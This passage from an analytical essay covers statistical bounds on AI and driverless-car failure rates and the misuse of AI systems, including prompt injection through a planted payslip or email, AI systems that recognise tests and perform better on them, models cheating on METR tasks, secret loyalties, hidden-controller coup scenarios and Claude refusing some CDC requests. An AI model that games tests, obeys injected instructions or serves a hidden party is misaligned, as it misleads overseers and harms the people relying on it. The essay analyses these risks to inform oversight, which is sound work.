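Estimating a rate takes much more testing than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The 1.96 is the normal distribution's value for 95% confidence. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, that would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. By the same formula, the office would need 960,000 cases to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%.

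*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with the binomial distribution. They used the normal distribution for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, but it is a reasonable approximation there because the expected number of deaths is 96.

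Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, has now almost covered the shorter distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would only just bring the upper bound down to the human rate. Waymo accordingly reports that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It has much stronger evidence about less severe outcomes, which it compares with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas:

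| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row is based on about 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the upper bound on the crash rate is roughly 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate, so luck cannot explain the gap.

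The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so drivers no safer than average would have a 15% chance of having none.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but they come from federally required crash reports, and outsiders can download the data. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of roughly the first 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

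The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, over about 50 million miles. Its figure for injury crashes, 81% fewer, is almost the same as Waymo's. For each of the 736 crashes they examined, from several companies, the IIHS researchers had to judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They decided that a driver would have done so in only 22% of them. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

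A crash rate also omits some failures. According to Hawkins (2026), some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may do serious harm without touching anything. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which its car may have played a part but was not hit, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits harm that Waymo's cars may have helped cause.

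There is therefore strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people in the places where they operate, but still little direct evidence about deaths. Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so the first passengers and the pedestrians who crossed in front of the cars had to rely on other evidence.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers who build flight controls faced this problem long before driverless taxis were in commercial use. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure must be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running in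 parallel.

Butler and Finelli also considered two possible shortcuts. One is a *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. They concluded that such models do not remove the need for excessive testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system can keep working when one version fails. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million cases. But showing that the failures are independent at such low rates is as hard as testing the finished system.

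The same objection applies if the benefits office runs a second assistant to check the first and multiplies their 2% error rates to get 0.04%. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks, so their error rates should not be multiplied. If the two assistants misread the same payslips, the second adds expense but catches few of the first's errors.

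Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also observed, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that society often asks for more dependability than engineers can demonstrate, even where they might be able to achieve it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

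Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because quantification isn't always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a firm that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right, and it fits the benefits office. One misdirected payment in 10,000 is a far higher failure rate than those the flight engineers could not verify, so testing for it is expensive but possible.

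### What prior evidence adds

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock on the grounds that nobody puts a system through 30,000 trials knowing nothing about it. Its author and his colleagues instead studied how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence that people already have in a car. They consider this more realistic because no company would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first.

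The 95% in the rule of three means that, in repeated tests, bounds calculated this way would be correct at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below the limit. Getting that probability requires *Bayesian* reasoning, which starts from a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Someone therefore has to state how likely a low failure rate seemed before the test.

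Let θ be the office's confidence, before testing, that a misdirected payment is impossible. With the remaining probability, 1 − θ, the failure rate is something else, and a cautious office assumes the value that would make its test least informative. That is a rate just above the limit p, because it is too high to accept but produces few failures. After n clean cases, the probability that the true rate is within the limit is then at least

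θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

With p at 1 in 10,000, an office that gives the idea even odds beforehand needs about 29,400 clean cases to become 95% sure, almost the same number as the rule of three gives. An office that starts 90% sure needs about 7,500. One that starts only 10% sure needs about 51,400, so the rule of three gives too few cases for a sceptic.

*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a doctoral thesis, develops conservative reasoning of this sort. It acknowledges that the results can be very pessimistic and proposes ways to moderate some of them. It argues that others could serve as a warning to regulators who receive a claim based on less rigorous reasoning.

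Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the fact that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. The remaining doubt can add more to the estimated risk than the claimed failure rate does. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the assistant misdirects fewer than 1 payment in 10,000, but knows nothing about the failure rate if that claim is wrong. In the worst case the assistant would then misdirect every payment, so the chance that the next payment goes astray could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 20. To get a more useful estimate, the engineer needs evidence that rules out the worst cases, and even a few hundred trials without a misdirected payment would provide much of it.

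The office also needs a good reason for its value of θ. It could put a short program between the assistant and the bank to reject any account number that isn't in the claimant's file. A programmer can read every line of it and may reasonably be 90% sure that it has no fault. Nobody can read a large language model that way, and performing well in a demonstration is no reason to think a model can't make an error. Prior evidence therefore helps most when designers move the critical step out of the model and into something simpler. The files could still contain wrong account numbers, so the office would need to test them too.

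### Failures that come in groups

All these figures assume that one failure doesn't change the probability of the next. Pan and colleagues checked this assumption using data on Californian test cars from 2017 to 2019. If the cars' *disengagements* (exits from autonomous mode) had occurred independently at a steady or smoothly changing rate per mile, the variance of the monthly counts would have been about equal to their mean. The ratio of actual to expected variance, φ, was about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI, so failures at those two companies bunched together more than chance would explain.

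Bunching makes trends less certain. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, nearly twice its standard error of 1.1 points. But correcting for bunching multiplies the standard error by √φ, raising it to 1.6 points, which makes the fall too small to distinguish from no change. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor in such cases instead of reporting progress. Cruise's improvement of 7% a month and Pony AI's of 14% remained clear after the same correction. The correction doesn't explain the bunching, which might have come from changes to the fleet or its routes.

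The analysis also shows why a count of failures means little without the distance driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58 disengagements but the highest rate, at 0.593 per thousand miles.

In a benefits office, failures could cluster because they share a cause. If a payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, the assistant might misread 40 claims in a week. Suppose every cause produces 40 failures. Then 30,000 cases without a failure show that new causes arise in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, but the failure rate could still be 40 times higher, or 1 in 250. Running the same claim 30,000 times would show even less, only that the assistant is consistent on that claim. And if a fraudster chooses the cases, past failure rates don't predict future ones.

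### Tests that differ from use

A test can support a low overall bound while establishing very little about a small group. If only 300 of the 30,000 clean cases came from people with several employers, the bound for those people is 3/300, or 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall, so the overall figure should not satisfy a claimant with two jobs, even if it satisfies the city.

The driving data have the same problem. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles of driving provide almost no evidence of how the cars would cope with a blizzard. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped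 in advance.

A tester can save time by seeking out conditions likely to cause failures. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate a test: run more cycles, make the inputs harder, or make the surrounding conditions worse, for example by breaking a tool the system needs. Waymo similarly reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

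This is useful evidence about an outcome for which there is still too little road mileage to draw a conclusion. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so testers cannot use them to find new kinds of crash that only software would cause. To estimate the failure rate in use from the failure rate on hard cases, testers have to know how often hard cases arise and test ordinary cases too.

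### Products that change during the test

The office needs more than seven months to collect 30,000 cases, and the assistant's developer may update the model several times in that period. Results from older versions may no longer apply after an update. If the office therefore counts only cases handled by the current version, and the model is updated every month, it never has more than about 4,200 cases, and the best bound it can reach is about 1 in 1,400.

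Waymo faces the same choice and mostly combines the miles from all its software releases. It points out that dividing the miles would leave too few for clear results, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers have long pooled data on different versions of safety features such as automatic braking. These are fair reasons for pooling when measuring the service's overall effect on road safety. But a passenger today relies on one release, which may be better or worse than the average.

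To show that a new release is safe, Waymo relies on tests of that release and a written safety case rather than on its pooled record. The operating area has also changed. Waymo (2026) reports that, between two updates of its data, its safety results held up as it joined up its service area around San Francisco and began serving airports, and its results in Atlanta reached statistical significance. This is some evidence that the record carries over to new conditions, though Waymo chooses where to expand and presumably picks places where it expects its cars to do well.

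Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change to an AI system as an engineer treats a repair, and comparing the failure rate before and after. When failures are rare, this comparison takes as long as the original test. The office could instead ask the developer to keep the version fixed for a year, but it would then miss improvements and some security fixes. Or it could keep the payment check in a separate program that only the city changes.

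### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015, investigators found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. The cars passed properly conducted, repeatable tests but polluted heavily on the road. Engineers had programmed this behaviour deliberately. AI developers have to consider whether training could produce something similar unintentionally, if a model learns to tell artificial tasks from real ones and behaves better on the artificial ones.

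A simple calculation shows how much this would weaken a test. Let r be the share of test cases that the assistant recognises, and suppose it never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is then (1 − r)f, where f is the rate in use. Thirty thousand clean cases still show that (1 − r)f is below 1 in 10,000, so the bound on f itself becomes

f < 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If the assistant recognises half the test cases, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. If it recognises nine in ten, the bound is 1 in 1,000, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. More test cases of the same kind help only if the assistant fails to recognise some of them, and the office would have to know what share it recognises to work out how many it needs.

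Measuring r is difficult. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks that a task looks artificial, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. They can also ask a model to sort real tasks from test tasks, but a model that can tell them apart may still behave the same way on both. A more direct check compares failure rates on test cases with those on live work of the same difficulty, though this again requires a great many cases if failures are rare.

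The office can avoid much of the problem by testing on live work. A senior clerk could decide a random sample of new claims a second time, without marking them in any way the assistant can see. Old claims are riskier because dates from three years ago or a missing payment record might reveal the test. Live testing isn't possible before the assistant goes into service, when the city most wants an answer. At that stage, the office could give it copies of the day's claims and hold back whatever it tries to send or pay, as long as nothing in the software shows that its actions have no effect.

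A system can also score higher by exploiting a test, without performing any better in use. Pan and colleagues raise this concern about systems that improve themselves, where a rising score may mean that the system has found a weakness in its grading. In that case, even a test that faithfully copies the real task gives a misleading result, because the grading is flawed.

### How thin the evidence is for long tasks

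Some agents now do jobs that take a skilled person most of a day, and for such jobs even common failures are hard to measure. The best-known figures come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

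For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide partly because the set contains few long tasks. One reader of the results noted that the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. Longer tasks are unlikely to be easier, so a handful of results probably distorted the pattern. If a model solves five of ten tasks of a given length, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 19% to 81%.

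An even chance of success is also far too low for most reliance, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. METR later corrected its modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and the model's 50% figure is now about 12 hours.

METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the two February figures are enough to extend it to 99% success, where it gives a task length of about nine seconds. This is not a measurement, because it extrapolates far beyond those two figures, and a few careless failures on very short tasks can change the curve's slope a great deal. But it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 14-hour horizon can be left alone for a day.

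The most capable models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The scoring of attempts can matter as much as their number. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider them robust. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, solves 8 honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts.

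The same limit applies to a different set of tasks, used to test a newer model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers without first writing out its reasoning, so the horizons are much shorter than METR's. The estimate is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solves nearly every task in the set. To narrow it, researchers would need harder tasks, and would first have to find people who can do them and time them doing it.

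## What repurposing is and why it matters to those who rely

Even if the benefits assistant rarely fails in honest use, a thief may still be able to deliberately steer it. To *repurpose* a system means to use it for ends that its planned purpose excludes, and repurposing that harms someone is *misuse*.

### One missing payment, four explanations

Suppose $600 of a claimant's rent support goes to a stranger's bank account. If the assistant misread a digit on a scanned form, that was an accident. If a clerk was using the assistant to clear a backlog of refunds, which nobody had tested it for, that was off-label use. The clerk wanted the right person to get the money, and the office would have shared that aim even if it disliked his method. If someone deliberately got the assistant to change the account number, that person repurposed it.

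The assistant might also have acquired a goal that nobody gave it, such as closing cases quickly whatever happens to the money. *Misalignment* is the usual word for a model whose goals, and therefore actions, depart from what its developers or deployers intended. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model in a government agency can be functionally indistinguishable from a dangerous member of staff. That is true of the damage, since the claimant is $600 short in every case. But the office has to respond differently. It can repair the form reader after an accident, test or block the new task after off-label use, and ask the developer for a different model if this one is misaligned. After a theft it has to expect the thief to come back with a better method. (Agents that exceed their task, like those that broke into Hugging Face, are not cases of repurposing unless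 a person steered them there.)

A clerk who uses the assistant to open a neighbour's file because he is worried about her is still using it for something its purpose excludes, even though his motive is kind. Other cases are harder to classify, such as people who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe such people in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved badly in 2016.

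### Safety and security

Engineers have traditionally treated accidents and attacks as separate subjects. Qi and colleagues explain that *safety* means preventing a system from harming the world around it, and *security* means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The nuclear industry has separate treaties for the two. A misread digit is a safety problem and a tampered account number is a security problem, but a security failure often leads to the kind of harm that safety engineers try to prevent. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition of safety.

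The two subjects also use different calculations. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate them from past data. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods. Qi and colleagues observe that if a fault occurs by accident once in a million times, an attacker may still be able to exploit it every time. In an office with 50,000 claims a year, such a fault would cause an accident about once in 20 years, but a gang that knew about it could file 200 false claims and succeed with all of them. Security engineers therefore prefer to consider the worst an attacker could do.

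The difference also explains a dispute about chatbots that people trick into describing how to build a bomb. Critics call the answers too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail failed regardless of how dangerous the answer was, and that developers should learn to protect it before models become more capable. This is a good reason for developers to study such attacks. It matters less to someone who relies on the chatbot for recipes, because she doesn't depend on that guardrail.

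The traditional definition of security covers only threats from outsiders, though a claimant can lose just as much to a clerk with a valid password or to the city itself.

### Users with harmful ends

Some people repurpose a system just by asking it for help it was not meant to give. A fraudster could ask the benefits assistant about dozens of invented households to learn which false details raise a payment.

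*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a far more serious case. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations over the following ten days.

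The spies were relying on Claude too. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so they had to check everything it reported.

These figures come from one company, which can see only how its own models are used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In a separate analysis, Anthropic describes 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number doesn't measure how common misuse is, because it leaves out everyone the company didn't catch.

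### Insiders

An insider abuses access they already have. *AI Integrity* (2026), which compares possible attackers on AI systems, rates the technical capability of insiders at AI developers as high because they have legitimate access and know the system. Each insider is still limited to their own access and expertise. In the benefits office, a clerk could look up a former partner's new address. A technician could edit the assistant's standing instructions so that it skips the income check on his cousin's claims.

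Something like the technician's edit happened at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person, but an outsider could not ordinarily have made the change. This one edit changed the answers many people received, and they had no way to see why.

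AI also increases what an insider can do with ordinary access. A clerk who opens files by hand might read 20 in an hour. If the assistant can search every file, the clerk can ask it for the addresses of all the women under 30 who have recently moved out of a shared home, and get the list within a minute.

### Outsiders who never log in

Agents read material that other people wrote, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish its deployer's instructions from instructions in a document. A payslip could contain an instruction to pay a different account. The clerk would not have asked for anything improper, and the claimant might not have seen the payslip. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*.

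In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email from an outsider could have made Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking a link. The case shows that such an attack was possible, though Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Anthropic lists prompt injection, the kind of attack used here, among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

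Outsiders can also steal an organisation's access to a model. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

### Owners and governments

A system's owners can change what it is for without tricking it or breaking into it. *Function creep* is the gradual extension of a system to purposes people did not have in mind when they accepted it. The city could first use the assistant to answer claimants' questions, later search the questions for signs of fraud, and eventually share them with the police.

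Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has undergone such a change. The agency that runs it long had a policy against sharing patients' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE also had a policy, since at least 2013, against using the data to enforce immigration law, according to a ruling quoted in MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026). The agency began sharing the data in June 2025, and more than 20 states sued. In December a judge allowed ICE to receive basic details about immigrants without lawful status. He wrote that such sharing "is clearly authorized by law", as WCBM's *Judge rules that Trump can share migrants’ Medicaid data with ICE* (2025) reports.

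The agency then sent ICE more than the order allowed, including a dataset on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. According to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), ICE passed this data to Palantir, a data analytics company whose app shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. Palantir said the dataset had since been purged, but ICE found that half a dozen users still had copies.

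This case is mainly about records, but a benefits assistant uses the same sort of records. The people who enrolled had given their addresses to get medical care. Now even immigrants in the country legally have to weigh health coverage against the risk that enrolling will make them or their relatives easier for ICE to find (Bangor Daily News, 2026). A new purpose can therefore be lawful and still defeat the expectations of people who relied on the old one.

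An owner or insider could also build a concealed purpose into the model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the developer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described the extreme version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. They argue that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them, or that someone could build military systems that pass every security test and later obey a hidden controller.

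The evidence for hidden loyalties is much more modest than the scenario. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers have trained narrow ones into openly available models. Nobody has settled whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to serve the party it is secretly loyal to. The paper also mentions that in July 2025 users found Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, since the definition requires intent, but users had no more warning than if someone had planned it.

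### The argument from integrity

For a person who relies on a system, the most direct reason to care about repurposing is that it can change what the system does for her. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. She relies on the system because of expectations that rest on evidence about its behaviour under its planned purpose.
2. Someone who can redirect the system can make those expectations false while leaving that evidence untouched.
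3. Her reliance is justified only if she has good reason to believe that the expectations still hold when she acts on them.
4. So she needs good reason to believe that redirection is bounded, meaning that it is rare enough, or can do little enough damage, for what she has at stake.

The benefits office can put a rough number on the bound. With a clerk checking the drafts, the office gains $75 on an average claim, compared with $70 when a clerk works alone. Suppose a fraudster redirects some claims in a way that always gets past the clerk. Each costs the office $1,900 for the wrong decision and $5 for the useless check. If a share r of claims is redirected, the assistant is worth using as long as

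75(1 − r) − 1,905r > 70

which means that r must be below about 1 in 400, or some 126 claims a year. Clerks working alone also fall for fraud, so r should count only the fraud that the assistant adds. The office cannot estimate r from last year's total in the way it estimates accuracy, because one successful fraudster may tell others.

Premise 2 is easy to overstate. Someone could sabotage almost anything that people rely on, and that bare possibility is not a good reason to stop relying on it. A dispute between Anthropic and the American government partly concerned this point. The Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to permit two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk. It argued that it could not trust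 Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models because the company's public criticism had become increasingly hostile.

This was an integrity argument from a relying party, and it failed for lack of evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models once the government had deployed them. The government conceded that the models were no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it had kept negotiating for a contract after the designation. The judge concluded that the designation was unlawful and that the government had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. She was deciding whether the government could punish Anthropic, not whether it was wise to rely on Claude, and she noted that the department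 was free to choose another supplier. But she examined who could redirect the system and what reason there was to think they would, and those are the right questions for any relying party.

### Knives, cars and telephones

One objection to requiring resistance to repurposing is that AI systems deserve no stricter treatment than other things people rely on. Anyone can stab someone with a bread knife, but this is no reason to doubt that it will cut bread. People justifiably rely on knives, cars and telephones even though all of them are easy to misuse, so resistance to repurposing can't be a general condition of justified reliance.

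The objection to the integrity argument succeeds for some uses of AI. A stranger's misuse of his own knife doesn't affect someone else's, and the 2025 espionage campaign likewise gave a Claude user no reason to distrust its help with a recipe. The spies used the same model, but nothing suggests that they changed the answers anyone else received. The condition therefore has to be about redirecting the system a particular person relies on, in a way that affects that person.

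It fails for uses in which other people can reach that system. A call to one's sister is no less reliable because criminals plan robberies by phone. But callers who pretend to be from the bank exploit people's reliance on the telephone, so people have learned not to give out their account details when it rings. Cars can be sabotaged too, but a saboteur has to get to each car, whereas a technician who edits the benefits assistant's instructions can affect all 50,000 of a year's claims with one edit.

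The city should therefore look at how its assistant connects to other people. An assistant that answers questions from a fixed set of rules and remembers nothing is fairly similar to a knife. If it also reads uploaded documents, searches every file and issues payments, the comparison no longer helps.

### The argument from harm to others

The people whom the spies attacked were mostly not relying on Claude at all, so the integrity argument does not protect them. Another argument starts from their position:

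1. People who rely on a system help to sustain it, through what they pay, the data they provide and the demand they create.
2. Some others can use the system, while it is available, to harm people who never agreed to that risk.
3. Those who decide that a risk will exist, and who can reduce it at a reasonable cost, owe protection to the people exposed to it.
4. So those who develop and deploy a widely used system owe third parties protection against its misuse.

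*Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) offers support for premise 3. It sorts the people around an AI system by whether they make decisions about a risk, benefit from it or are exposed to it. Someone who is exposed but has no say depends on the decision-makers, who are responsible for the risks their decisions impose on her. The paper also distinguishes harms from wrongs. A reckless driver who hits nobody harms no one, but may still wrong the people he endangers. On that view, a developer that released a dangerous system without precautions could wrong people even if nobody misused it.

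Societies ask for more protection against misuse as the possible harm grows and as someone gains the means to prevent it. Knife makers don't owe the public protection against every stabbing, but drivers need licences, cars carry number plates, and phone companies can trace calls. This pattern suggests why AI developers should owe more than knife makers do. A developer that runs a model on its own computers provides a continuing service, so it can see at least some misuse and close the accounts involved, which a knife maker cannot do after a sale. A developer that lets people download a model gives up most of that control, so it has to take its precautions before the release.

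The amount of harm also depends on *uplift*, which is how much the system adds to what an attacker could do without it. The evidence for uplift is suggestive. Anthropic describes a criminal who used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. It also says that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But these are the developer's judgements about cases it selected as notable, and nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison. The 2025 spies mostly used publicly available hacking tools, and a state could have hired more hackers.

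The harm that the system prevents also counts. Anthropic argues in its 2025 report that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because the same abilities are crucial for defence, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. This argument is reasonable if defenders gain more than attackers do, but the report measures neither gain, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its 2026 report is less encouraging. It describes an attacker whose agents rebuilt his malicious software whenever a security product detected it, and concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. Even if the benefits are larger overall, the people whom the spies attacked are still owed reasonable precautions.

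### Whether individuals should stop relying

A person's reliance on an AI system is justified if good evidence indicates that the system will do what she expects, even if others misuse it. If someone else uses the system in an intrusion at a chemical company, that has no bearing on whether the recipe it gives her is right. The harm may be a moral reason to stop supporting the system by canceling her subscription, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the system will do what she expects.

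It is usually a weak reason as well. If one of several million customers leaves, the developer will still run the same model and the same attackers will still use it. Millions of customers leaving together could change what the developer does, which is how a boycott works, but most people who rely on AI are in a poor position to attempt one. For example, the claimant in the benefits office cannot decline to have her claim assessed.

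The argument therefore applies mainly to large-scale decisions to develop, deploy and buy AI systems. The city can make safeguards a condition of its contract, and a developer may listen to a customer of that size. The city also has direct duties to the people in its files, because connecting the assistant to those files gives others new ways to harm those people. An individual can be in the same position on a small scale. A landlord who gives an agent access to his tenants' bank details is no longer just a user, and he can be justified in relying on the agent for his own purposes but still be careless with his tenants' details.

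### Who decides what counts as illegitimate

Somebody has to choose which uses a planned purpose excludes. In the dispute over Claude, both the developer, Anthropic, and the customer claimed that authority. Anthropic set limits on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company believed that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

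These reasons deserve different weight. A developer that has tested its model usually knows better than a customer where the model fails, so the customer ought to consider the developer's warning about weapons as evidence. But the developer has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a society should permit.

The government's objection was about control. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

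This is a serious point. A commander needs to predict what a system will do, and a system that may refuse an order to prevent repurposing is less predictable. In this case, though, the limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Built-in limits, however, can lead a system to refuse requests. In 2025, the American public health agency, the CDC, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version, whose safeguards were designed for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government to enable suitable use, but the agency depended on the company to make the change.

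A standard of "all lawful uses" offers little protection against a government, which can change the law or ignore it. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for certain records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. In the Medicaid case, a court found the basic change of purpose lawful, which did not help people who had enrolled under the earlier policy.

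The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Congress should settle the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A legislature has a better claim than a company or a ministry to set limits that bind both. But legislatures are slow, and until Congress acts, a developer's refusal may be the only limit in place.

Resistance to repurposing may also protect the developer's power over everyone else. A system that resists repurposing by users, insiders and outsiders can still be repurposed by whoever controls its training and instructions. Douglas and colleagues would say that people who depend on that party are at risk of domination, even if it currently treats them well. A developer could label competition, criticism or embarrassing research as misuse, and better safeguards would make the resulting restrictions harder to get around.

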